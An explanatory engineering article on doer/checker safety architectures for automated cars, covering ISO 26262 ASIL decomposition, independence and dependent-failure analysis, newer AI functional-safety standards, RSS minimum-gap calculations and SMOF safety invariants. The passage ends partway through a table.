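# Doer/checker architectures in automated driving and what they demand of the checker

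## What is a doer/checker pair, and why build one?

A doer/checker pair consists of two components that share one safety-related function. The doer performs the function. In an automated car, it plans a path and a speed, and it can be as complicated as its builders like. The checker tests the doer's output, rejects any output that would lead to harm if the car carried it out, and commands a safe action instead. The builders must then prove a great deal about the checker but, ideally, fairly little about the doer. The doer is also called the actuator, commander or nominal channel, and the checker is also called the monitor, supervisor or safety layer.

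### One control cycle

For example, a car might be driving through a car park at just under 5 m/s (18 km/h). Its doer is a learned planner, a neural network trained on recorded examples of driving. In each control cycle, the planner proposes a path for the next few seconds. The checker receives that path along with the car's state and the positions and speeds of nearby road users. It assumes each road user keeps a constant velocity and looks for a collision in which the car would be at fault. If it finds none, the path goes to the brake and steering controllers. If it finds one within 2.0 s, it discards the path and brakes at 4.05 m/s². The car then stops after about 1.2 s and 3 m, whereas the original plan could have carried it nearly 10 m in two seconds.

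The numbers come from *Mosaic* (2026), which describes a framework for combining rule-based and learned motion planners. Two of its planners came with this check built in, active only below 5 m/s. *Mosaic* turns off the built-in checks and puts a single verifier outside both planners, where it applies the same collision test to every proposal at every speed and ties each rejection to a component and a reason. A checker is useful only if it keeps working when the doer fails, and a fault that corrupts a planner's path may also corrupt a check that runs inside the same planner.

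*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a fuller design, in which a monitor returns either "allow" or "intervene" each time it runs, and a selector passes the doer's command, rejects it or hands the car to a fallback. The fallback is a simpler driving function that takes the car to safety. The monitor can intervene needlessly, which delays the car and in fast traffic may lead to a collision from behind, or it can allow an unsafe plan, which is the failure the checker is meant to prevent. The paper's synthetic log contains both errors. In one entry, a car travelling at 14.8 m/s closes at 7.3 m/s on an object 22.4 m away, and the monitor intervenes although the plan was safe. Two entries later, with the object 20.9 m away, it allows a plan that it should have stopped.

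### Integrity levels, safe states and other terms

How much a developer has to prove about a component depends on its integrity level, which is the rigour its development requires given the risk its failure would cause. The main standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). Its vocabulary defines four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A, the least stringent, to D, the most. Engineers determine the level by rating each hazardous event for severity, exposure (roughly, how often the situation arises) and controllability (the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time). Removing the driver removes most of the controllability, so the steering and braking decisions of a driverless car tend to be rated near the top of the scale. The label QM, for quality management, is below A and is not an ASIL. It marks requirements for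 which ordinary quality processes suffice.

ISO 26262 defines a safe state as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk in case of a failure. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2021) drops the reference to failure and applies the term to any state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. The broader definition suits a checker better, because a learned planner can propose something dangerous even when no part of it has failed.

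A fail-silent component stops producing output when it fails. That is tolerable in electronic stability control, which can switch itself off and light a warning lamp while the driver carries on. The steering of a driverless car at speed needs a fail-operational system, one that keeps a needed function running after a failure. Authors disagree about how much of the function must keep running. Stolte and colleagues found that some use the term to mean full performance, and others only a core function that lasts until the system reaches a safe state. The weaker definition is enough for a doer/checker pair, provided that the system can reach the safe state.

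SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines two further terms. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving function is designed to work, such as the roads, weather, time of day and traffic. It can be very narrow, as in SAE's example of a truck that carries parts from one seaport to one distribution centre in daylight. The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state to which a person or the automated system brings a vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) lists typical causes, including mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system and departure from the operational design domain.

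A minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe. SAE's definition covers a car that stops in its own lane as well as one that first leaves the traffic, and stopping in the fast lane of a motorway can be dangerous. A draft of ISO 21448, the companion standard for hazards that arise without a fault, equated the minimal risk condition with the safe state. Stolte and colleagues distinguish the two because the risk in the condition a vehicle actually reaches may still exceed the accepted level.

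### Why a learned doer resists a high rating

One might hope to settle the matter by driving the car until everyone is satisfied. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, worked out what this would take. Suppose a fleet of a million vehicles, each driven one hour a day, and suppose that society will put up with one catastrophic computing failure in the whole fleet every 1,000 days. Then

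10⁶ vehicles × 1 hour per day × 1,000 days = 10⁹ vehicle hours per failure.

Demonstrating such a rate on the road takes more than 10⁹ hours of driving. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), so a tester who wants 95% confidence that λ is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour needs about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a catastrophic failure. A thousand test cars running day and night would take some 340 years. If one failure occurs along the way, the tester needs about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours in total. Only the million cars themselves could collect the evidence in a reasonable time, and they would already be on sale.

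Salako and Muhammad review several methods that improve on simply accumulating road miles. Testers can simulate rare and dangerous scenarios far more often than they occur on the road, but they typically need a validated simulation model. Bayesian methods let an assessor combine road hours with earlier evidence about the software. Salako and Muhammad note that these Bayesian methods also identify circumstances in which no feasible amount of operational testing can demonstrate the desired reliability.

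Safety standards therefore rely heavily on evidence of how the developers built the software, and use testing largely to confirm that the process worked. ISO 26262 uses the V-model as its reference process. Developers work down one arm of the V from requirements to design to implementation, then work up the other, testing each stage against the specification it came from. For software, this means written safety requirements, verification of each unit, integration tests and tests of the embedded software. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) objects that linear processes like this give machine learning little flexibility, but the difficulty is more fundamental than that.

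A learned planner's requirements are implicit in its training data. Nobody writes down what it should do when, for example, a cyclist appears from behind a van at an unmarked junction, so a gap in the data is a missing requirement that no reviewer will find by reading a specification. A reviewer also cannot read the rules that the network has learned, because they are spread across an enormous number of numerical weights, and good behaviour on one input is only limited evidence of good behaviour on a slightly different one. Any retraining calls for revalidation, because it can shift weights throughout the network, and fixing the planner's behaviour at one junction may spoil it at another. Test results for the old version do not carry over to the new one without further argument.

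So a developer can provide neither the mileage nor the documentation for a learned doer. To use one in a function rated ASIL D, the developer must either find a new kind of evidence or design the system so that safety does not depend on the doer.

### The proposal of 2016

Koopman and Wagner conceded that the algorithms behind high-level autonomy remain very hard to certify, but argued that developers could instead design the surrounding system so that existing software safety methods apply. They used an existing architecture, the monitor/actuator pair (another name for the doer/checker pair), which keeps the most complex driving functions separate from simpler safety functions.

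The proposal divides the requirements as well as the hardware and software. Functional requirements go to the doer: reach the destination, merge smoothly, do not make the passengers sick. A separate set of requirements, purely about safety, goes to the checker. The two sets differ in kind. It is hard to specify a graceful merge, and much easier to specify that the car must always keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead. The doer may then carry a low ASIL, while the checker carries the high one. (ISO 26262 has rules for dividing a safety requirement between redundant elements, under the name of ASIL decomposition, and they demand sufficient independence between the two.)

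Once the doer and checker are separated, a doer failure becomes a matter of availability, which ISO defines as a product's capability to provide its function on demand. If the planner proposes nonsense once an hour, the car stops once an hour, which would make it commercially useless but need not hurt anyone.

That conclusion holds only under three conditions:

1. The checker must work from a complete notion of unsafe. It has to recognise every output of the doer that would lead to harm within the operational design domain.
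2. There must be a safe state, and the checker must be able to bring the vehicle to it after a rejection without relying on the doer.
3. The developers must build the checker to the full integrity level of the original function, and must make sure that a latent fault, one that stays unnoticed until the faulty part is needed, cannot leave the car with a checker that no longer rejects anything.

If a checker tests for collisions but ignores traffic lights, the doer alone is responsible for stopping at red, so that part of the doer needs a high safety rating after all. A checker that detects every hazard but can only cut the power is of little use in a tunnel, where the vehicle may need to drive a short distance to reach safety. If developers build the checker no more carefully than the doer, they only add a second component that can't be trusted.

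The design also makes economic sense only if the checker is much simpler than the doer, though safety does not strictly require this. If recognising a bad path takes as much perception and prediction as planning a good one, the developers must build a checker nearly as complex as the doer to ASIL D, which is the work they wanted to avoid.

### Older relatives

The pattern is older than automated driving. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 descends, describes a diverse monitor, formerly called a safety bag. This is an independent computer, built to a different specification, that ensures the main computer acts safely even if it does not act correctly. Aircraft flight controls use commander/monitor pairs, in which one channel drives the control surface and a second shuts the first off when the two disagree. The monitor usually computes much the same function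 as the commander, whereas a driving checker should need to compute less than its doer. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture lets a complex controller run a system until the system nears a state from which a simple, trusted controller could not recover, then switches to the simple one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies Sha's idea to neural networks, with a safety monitor that triggers the switch. It reports that the design handled the networks' unsafe behaviour reasonably well on an inverted pendulum and a small wheeled rover, neither of which was tested in traffic.

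### End-to-end driving and the return of the question

Koopman and Wagner wrote when most automated cars still ran a chain of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, many of them full of handwritten rules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how the industry has since moved towards end-to-end learning, in which a single jointly trained model turns raw sensor data into driving actions. In 2024, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with one neural network. Rivian has since set out a plan to train large driving models on data from its own fleet, and in early 2026 NVIDIA presented a platform for building and validating automated driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez view the shift favourably. They count among its strengths behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed and a cycle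 in which developers collect difficult cases from the fleet, retrain and redeploy. Both make a learned doer hard for a safety assessor to rate, and they now extend to the whole driving task.

For now, a person often does the checking. In the supervised products that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, the driver watches the road and takes over when the system goes wrong, and Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin began in June 2025 with a safety driver in the passenger seat. Stolte and colleagues observe that vehicle automation makes the safety argument harder because the driver can no longer serve as a fallback. In a driverless service, something on board has to take the driver's place.

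Recent surveys of machine learning for driving reach the same conclusion. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most public work in the field reports better benchmark results but few formal guarantees, and expects that practical systems will need runtime mechanisms to constrain or monitor the learned planner. Developers can add these without giving up end-to-end learning. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites an existing research monitor that compares an end-to-end planner's path with the predicted motion of surrounding road users and hands control to a fallback when it finds a hazard, much like the checker in the car park. The monitor that *Drive the Thoughts* itself proposes instead tests whether the path agrees with the manoeuvre that the driving model has described in words. A mismatch may well be a useful warning, but agreement doesn't show that the path is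 safe, because a model can describe a dangerous manoeuvre accurately and then carry it out.

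## What does ISO 26262 let the doer give up, and on what conditions?

ISO 26262 lets developers build a doer under ordinary quality management alone, provided that a checker takes over the safety requirements they drop from the doer. This is allowed under ASIL decomposition, an exception to the usual rule that a function's ASIL applies to every component that could cause the function to fail.

### From hazard to ASIL

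Engineers first list the ways in which a function could malfunction, then combine each malfunction with the driving situations in which it could do harm. They rate every resulting hazardous event on three scales, which Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, sets out. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries), exposure from E0 (the situation almost never arises) to E4 (it arises very often), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). An event with a zero on any scale gets QM. For the rest, the engineers can add up the three numbers:

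An S + E + C sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives ASIL B, 7 gives ASIL A, and 6 or less gives QM.

Suppose a planner steers towards a pedestrian in city traffic. The result could be fatal (S3), and cars meet pedestrians on almost every city trip (E4). If an attentive driver would normally brake in time, the engineers might choose C2, and the sum of the three ratings (3 + 4 + 2 = 9) gives ASIL C. Without a driver they have to choose C3, which raises the event to ASIL D. If they had rated the event easy to control (C1), removing the driver would have raised it two levels, from ASIL B to ASIL D.

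Schildbach expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 in general once the car drives itself, because the person inside may be blind or never have learned to drive. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* does not limit controllability to the driver, so a pedestrian who jumps clear also counts, but that is a weak basis for a lower rating. Still, not every hazard of a driverless car is ASIL D. ASIL D requires a sum of 10, which only the worst class on all three scales produces, and a fatal, uncontrollable event in a less common situation (E3) gets ASIL C.

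For each hazardous event, the engineers write a safety goal, from which they derive requirements for the system and then for its hardware and software. Each requirement inherits the highest ASIL among its parents. Automotive SPIN's *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011) gives the example of a microprocessor that reads several sensors and decides whether to run an electric motor. The safety goal, rated ASIL D, is to avoid running the motor when it should be off. Each sensor measures something different, and a fault in any one of them could start the motor, so every sensor inherits ASIL D. By the same logic, a learned planner that can steer a driverless car into a pedestrian inherits ASIL D, which its developers have no good way to meet.

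### The permitted splits

Decomposition lowers the ASIL along this chain of inheritance. Developers replace one safety requirement with two redundant requirements and allocate them to sufficiently independent elements, which may then carry lower ASILs. The rules are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), and they permit only certain combinations:

| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
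|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the two levels in every split add up to the original. This is only a memory aid, since ASILs are categories of rigour, not quantities.

The letter outside the brackets is the level to which developers must build the element, and the letter inside is the ASIL of the safety goal from which the requirement came. From the label D(D), a later engineer can tell that the component is half of a pair and that its partner may have been built with less care. An element labelled QM(D) is still part of an ASIL D safety argument, so its developers must follow rules that do not apply to a plain QM element such as the radio. The letter in brackets stays the same if the element is split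 again. For example, the software documentation of No Magic, which makes a modelling tool for engineers, allows A(D) to be split into A(D) and QM(D).

Of the three ways to split ASIL D, only D(D) + QM(D) is much use for a learned planner. In the other two, the planner would need at least ASIL A, and therefore at least some of the written requirements and software verification that a neural network cannot readily supply.

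Where one element performs the intended function and the other is a safety mechanism that monitors it, the safety mechanism should carry the highest decomposed ASIL under the standard. In ISO usage, "should" marks a recommendation, so the reverse is not strictly forbidden, but it would mean building the planner to ASIL D.

These rules are from the 2018 edition, which is still in force. The comment period on the second working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* closed on 3 March 2026, but working drafts circulate within the committee, so designers have no public draft of the new decomposition rules to work from. The hardware volume, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, is further along, and the ballot on its draft international standard is listed for 14 October 2026. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) put the release of the whole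 new edition no earlier than 2027.

### A collision requirement, divided

A designer can split the requirement "do not command a path that collides", rated ASIL D, between a learned planner and a checker. The planner receives the requirement "propose only paths that do not collide", labelled QM(D). The checker receives "let no colliding path through, and bring the car to a safe state instead", labelled D(D).

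Under Part 9, the doer and the checker must each satisfy the original requirement independently. One test for the checker is to imagine a planner that proposes the most dangerous path it can find in every control cycle. A checker that works as specified must still prevent a collision. A checker that catches only the planner's occasional errors, or that raises an alarm and leaves the response to the planner, fails this test.

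A planner that works as specified must propose only safe paths, even without the checker. Its team can't leave out obstacle avoidance on the grounds that the checker will deal with obstacles, because the planner's requirement and the checker's would then no longer be redundant. The QM label only relaxes how rigorously the team must show that it has met the planner's requirement.

Everything the checker needs inherits its ASIL D: the sensors, the software that finds road users in the sensor data, the selector that blocks the path, and the connection to the brakes. The checker in the car park needed the positions and speeds of nearby road users. If it gets them from the same learned perception system as the planner, that system inherits ASIL D, as the sensors on the electric motor did, because it has no redundant partner and a fault in it can defeat both the planner and the checker. The developers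 have then freed the planner from ASIL D but still have a neural network that must meet it.

| Demand | Planner alone | Planner with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the planner's software | ASIL D | QM(D) |
| Developing the checker's software | none | ASIL D(D) |
| Limit on random hardware faults | ASIL D | ASIL D, for the pair together |
| Integrating the elements | ASIL D | ASIL D |
| Showing that planner and checker are independent | none | required |

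Nothing in the right-hand column is missing from the total. The ASIL D software work has moved from the planner to the checker, and the developers have some new work besides. Ward, Jesty and Rivett (2009), in *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis*, describe such splits as architectural decisions that distribute the required risk reduction among the parts of a system, which is an accurate way to put it. Any saving therefore depends on how simple the checker is, and the perception it relies on counts too. (What the ASIL D work consists of is a matter for a later section.)

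### Showing independence

Sari and Reuss (2019) note in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* that both requirements keep the original ASIL if the two elements are not sufficiently independent. The planner then returns to ASIL D, and the developers also have to build a checker.

Developers show independence through an analysis of dependent failures. Two failures A and B are dependent when the chance that they occur together is not simply the product of their separate chances:

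P(A and B) ≠ P(A) × P(B).

Such failures arise in two ways. In a cascading failure, one element's fault causes the other to fail, as when the planner overwrites the checker's memory or uses up its processor time. In a common cause failure, one event disables both, such as the loss of a shared power supply or an error in a software library that both teams used.

exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* separates independence from the weaker property of freedom from interference. Interference is a cascading failure that passes from an element with a lower ASIL, or none, to one with a higher ASIL and leads to the violation of a safety requirement. A planner that cannot disturb the checker is therefore free from interference with it, but the pair may still depend on a single camera that mud can cover. Decomposition demands that developers deal with both kinds of failure.

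By default, all software on one control unit must meet the highest ASIL present there, so a QM planner that shares a computer with an ASIL D checker would have to meet ASIL D too. Schildbach lists measures that avoid this by preventing interference between the components. Developers put the components in separate partitions, and a memory protection unit stops each from reading or writing the other's memory. A central watchdog makes sure that each task runs in the right order and gets its allotted time. End-to-end protection guards messages between control units against corruption. He adds that preventing interference can be a big challenge in automated vehicles because they typically have a centralised architecture.

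Common causes are harder to rule out, especially in software. Giving the two jobs to separate teams helps less than one might expect. Schildbach cites experiments in which independently written versions of the same program tended to contain the same errors. A checker has some advantage because it solves a different problem from the planner. But two teams can still misread the same requirement, and two networks trained on the same badly labelled images may well overlook the same cyclist. The standard sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient" independence, so the developers have to argue that their design is independent enough, and an assessor has to accept the argument.

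### What stays at ASIL D

Decomposition reduces demands that concern systematic failures. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design or the development process, such as a wrong requirement or a coding error, and only a change to the design or process removes it. A random hardware failure, such as a failed memory cell, can occur even in a perfectly designed computer, and the quality of the documentation does not affect its likelihood. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by participants in the drafting of ISO 26262, stresses that the method was never intended to lower the ASIL of hardware with respect to random failures, and reports that some companies had applied it in ways inconsistent with the standard's intent.

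The 2018 edition, as quoted in the Chinese engineering blog post *ISO26262 Part 9 之 ASIL分解的意义*, follows this distinction. Developers may build each element to its decomposed ASIL, as a minimum, at the system, software and hardware levels. The exceptions are the hardware architectural metrics, which measure how well the design copes with single and latent faults, and the evaluation of how often random hardware failures violate the safety goal. In an answer to a reader, the consultancy FS Micro applied the rule to a microcontroller labelled QM(D) and concluded that it no longer had software safety requirements, but that its hardware still had to meet the ASIL D targets.

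Schildbach gives the target for ASIL D as 10 FIT, where one FIT (failure in time) is one failure in 10⁹ hours. Suppose that the planner's computer, a large and fast one, suffers faults that could produce a dangerous path at a rate of 1,000 FIT. Suppose also that the checker's control unit uses up 3 FIT of the budget, a value that Schildbach mentions for a unit designed to the standard. If the checker catches a share c of the planner's dangerous faults in time, then, leaving all other hardware aside,

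1,000 × (1 − c) + 3 ≤ 10, so c ≥ 0.993.

The checker must therefore catch at least 99.3% of the planner's dangerous hardware faults, although the planner's software is only QM.

The two teams may follow different processes until their work is combined, but developers must also integrate and test the pair to the original level, ASIL D. This makes sense because an error in the selector between planner and checker could remove the protection the checker provides.

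### A planner with nothing wrong with it

Suppose the planner pulls out in front of a cyclist partly hidden by a van. The engineers find no failed chip, coding error or corrupted message. The network computed exactly the function its training produced, and that function handles partly hidden cyclists badly.

ISO 26262 does little to address a planner that works as designed but drives badly. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent. Schildbach concludes that functional safety does not cover whether the intended behaviour is itself safe. The scope of Part 9 also excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems. The planner's bad driving is a performance limitation, which is the subject of ISO 21448, the standard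 on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

At the level of the whole vehicle, hitting a cyclist can reasonably be called a malfunction, since the designers surely intended the car not to do so, and the boundary between the standards is less sharp than their titles suggest. But calling it a malfunction does not help the developers much. They would fix a systematic failure by finding its cause in the design and correcting it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors give an incomplete view of the scene and partly because the components are inherently statistical. A detector that misses one pedestrian in ten thousand at dusk may contain no particular mistake that a more careful process would have prevented.

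Decomposition therefore cannot show that the planner is safe. The labels D(D) and QM(D) govern how carefully each element is built, while ISO 21448 requires the remaining risk from the function as a whole to be acceptable and has no integrity levels to divide. Developers can count the checker as a measure against the planner's performance limitations, but the ASIL D label does not show how well the checker works in the situations where the planner is weak, so they need separate evidence of that.

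A checker can meet its requirement and still approve an unsafe path. If it assumes that everyone keeps a constant velocity, it will approve a path that hits a child who suddenly starts to run. The checker may also rely on a component that detects when the car has left its operational design domain. The National Academies note that a learned detector of this kind makes errors of its own.

Planner and checker may share a limitation without either one failing. In thick fog, two cameras with separate power supplies and software can both miss a pedestrian while working exactly as designed. An analysis that looks only for failures would miss this. Sari and Reuss therefore propose extending the analysis of dependent failures to such shortcomings, along the whole chain from camera, radar and lidar through perception to the driving decision. This extension seems essential for a learned doer, because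 the checker is there mainly to stop bad driving by a planner that has no fault.

### Newer documents on supervised AI

Several documents published since 2018 deal directly with learned components. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 says the most about pairing them with a conventional supervisor. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The technical report covers functional safety in general, not just in cars, and its scope explicitly includes using non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe.

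TR 5469 describes two arrangements that correspond to a checker. In one, a monitor detects potentially unsafe behaviour and switches to a simpler back-up function built without AI. In the other, a supervision function, sometimes called a safety cage, confines the AI system's output to a safe range. Developers may build the monitor with AI, but they then have to justify its independence from the system it monitors. TR 5469 also warns that overly simple limits can leave the AI system doing little more than imitating the limiter, which defeats the purpose of using AI.

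How much a developer must prove about the doer depends on how its technology and its use are classified. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards, Class II can meet them with additional methods, and for Class III no sufficient methods are known. Deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. Usage Level A covers AI inside a safety function, and Level B covers AI used only to develop one. At Level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At Level D, segregation and control of the AI's behaviour prevent any effect on the safety function.

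A doer whose checker carries the whole safety function seems to fit Level C of TR 5469 more naturally than Level D, where any class of technology is acceptable under existing concepts of risk reduction. The document's example of Level C is an AI technique that changes how often a system calls on its safety function, and a planner does this whenever it proposes a bad path. At Level C, a Class II planner needs an appropriate set of requirements, and the document has no known solution for a Class III planner. On this reading, developers must still show something about the doer even when it has a checker.

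Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* stresses that TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives guidance and imposes no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. The first, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, was registered in May 2024 and is to contain requirements. The second gives guidance, and its scope in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* again includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The third consists of examples, and the comment period on ISO/IEC's committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

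ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers both the risk from insufficient outputs of AI elements and the risk from systematic errors and random hardware errors, which the older standards treat separately. It therefore applies to both the cyclist behind the van and the failed memory cell. The table of contents of ISO's August 2024 draft lists a clause on choosing architectural measures for AI systems, with examples, and a supervisor is one such measure. ISO published the specification in December 2024 and marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, though it has abandoned two preliminary projects for a successor.

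ISO/TS 5083:2025 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems as a whole. In the Chinese version of its preview, UL Solutions expects the third edition of ISO 26262 to align with both this document and ISO/PAS 8800. It also expects the software volume to become easier to apply to machine learning, with changes that include guidance on handling training data. If the published edition includes these changes, a learned planner might one day meet an ASIL of its own, and splits such as C(D) + A(D) would become worth considering.

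UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products whose third edition dates from 2023, instead centres on a safety case, a structured argument in which, according to the National Academies, evidence and reasoning must support every claim. A developer who relies on a doer/checker pair would have to argue explicitly, with evidence for each claim, that the checker recognises unsafe paths, can bring the car to safety and is independent of the planner.

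## How does a checker decide that an output is unsafe?

A checker predicts what would happen if the car carried out the doer's output, then compares the prediction with a definition of "unsafe" that engineers wrote in advance. The definition can be a minimum distance, a list of forbidden states or a kind of evidence that the doer must supply. Each of these also requires engineers to choose some numbers, which can affect whether the checker rejects a path.

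### A single check

Most checkers receive the same inputs as the one in the car park: the proposed path or command, the car's own state, and the positions and speeds of surrounding objects. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Its monitor predicts the car's state at a fixed number of future time steps and tests each predicted state. If any fails, the monitor discards the command, and a fallback follows the lane at reduced speed. The monitor has to look ahead because a command that is harmless now can, two seconds later, leave the car too close to the vehicle in front to stop.

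This monitor also rejects commands that would prevent the car from completing its mission. That may be useful to the operator, but Koopman and Wagner would leave such functional requirements to the doer.

Some checkers can modify a command as well as accept or reject it. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes gates that do this, for example by reducing an acceleration to the highest safe value. The car then carries out a command that the doer never proposed, so the safety argument has to cover both the checker's corrections and its rejections.

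The check must also finish in time. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car covers 2 m every tenth of a second, so a slow checker judges a situation that has already changed. A sensible design sets a deadline and rejects any output the checker has not judged by then.

Some runtime monitors look for signs of an unfamiliar situation instead of testing the output. *Drive the Thoughts* lists several, such as a network trained to reproduce its own input, where a poor reproduction suggests that the input is unfamiliar. But a planner can choose a safe path in an unfamiliar scene or a dangerous one in a familiar scene.

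### A minimum distance

The best-known distance rule comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They concede that no car can guarantee to avoid every accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has no escape if its neighbours steer into it, and a rule against being in that position would keep it off the road. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident.

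The model turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The rule about hitting someone from behind gives a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

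If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The symbols are:

- d: the minimum safe gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car
- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the response time, before the rear car starts to brake
- a: the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time
- b_min: the braking that the rear car achieves at the least once it responds
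- b_max: the hardest braking expected of the front car

The formula assumes a bad case for both cars. The front car brakes at b_max and stops after a distance of v_f²/(2·b_max). The rear car accelerates for the whole response time, reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ, and then brakes only at b_min. The minimum gap is the difference between the two stopping distances. Comparing the stopping points is enough because, when b_min is smaller than b_max, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped.

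Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

| Distance in metres | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car at its original speed during the response time | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Rear car while braking | 57.8 | 66.1 |
| Front car while braking (subtracted) | −25.0 | −25.0 |
| Minimum gap | about 43 | about 63 |

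If the doer proposes a path that leaves a gap of 50 m, a checker with a response time of 0.5 s accepts it and a checker with a response time of 1 s rejects it. Rejection starts at a response time of about 0.68 s. Raising b_min to 6 m/s² reduces the minimum gap for ρ = 1 s to about 41 m, so the checker accepts the path again, although the road, the cars and the path have not changed.

Engineers can measure the parameters that describe the car itself, but b_max is an assumption about how hard the car ahead can brake. If that car brakes harder than b_max, the guarantee no longer holds. If engineers make b_max infinite to be safe, the checker treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the minimum gap in the example rises to about 68 m even with the shorter response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. They argue that regulators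 should set the values, because these determine what a driver may assume about everyone else. They also allow for different values on wet or icy roads, which would require the checker to know the road's condition.

RSS also prescribes what the car must do when the gap becomes too small. The car may accelerate at a rate of up to a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it is stationary and the gap is still too small, it must not start. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction. Each dangerous period begins from a safe gap and ends without a collision, either at another safe gap or at a standstill, so the same argument applies to the next one.

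With several cars nearby, a checker can work out the limit each one places on its own car's acceleration and apply the strictest. This takes little computation, but it works only because the safety definitions don't require a car to speed up when another approaches from behind. If they did, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that the longitudinal rule prevents collisions, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. It then translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and derives monitors that measure whether simulated cars move as the model assumes.

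The checker's calculation depends on the measured gap being correct. If the perception system reports a 40 m gap as 45 m, a checker with a response time of 0.5 s will accept a path it should reject. The arithmetic is easy to build to ASIL D, but the perception system that supplies v_f and the gap is not.

### Rules derived from a hazard analysis

RSS starts from the legal duty to take reasonable care and applies it to any car. *SMOF* (Safety MOnitoring Framework; Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) instead starts from an analysis of what can go wrong with one particular machine. It comes from LAAS, a robotics and computing laboratory in Toulouse.

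Analysts apply guide words such as "no" or "later" to each step of the machine's work. *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that hands something to a worker. If it presents its gripper later than expected, the worker may no longer be paying attention, and the arm may hit them. For a factory robot with an arm on a moving platform, the analysis produced 100 deviations with some degree of severity and 13 safety invariants, which are conditions that must hold at all times.

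One invariant is that the arm must be folded whenever the platform's speed is at or above a limit V₀. Machin, Dufossé and colleagues (2014), in *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking*, show how to turn it into rules. They add a warning margin m below the limit, so that the monitor can act before the robot breaks the invariant. With three ranges of speed and two positions of the arm, the robot has six possible states:

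| Speed of the platform | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below V₀ − m | Safe | Safe |
| From V₀ − m up to V₀ | Warning: keep the arm folded | Warning: brake |
| V₀ or above | Warning: keep the arm folded | Catastrophic |

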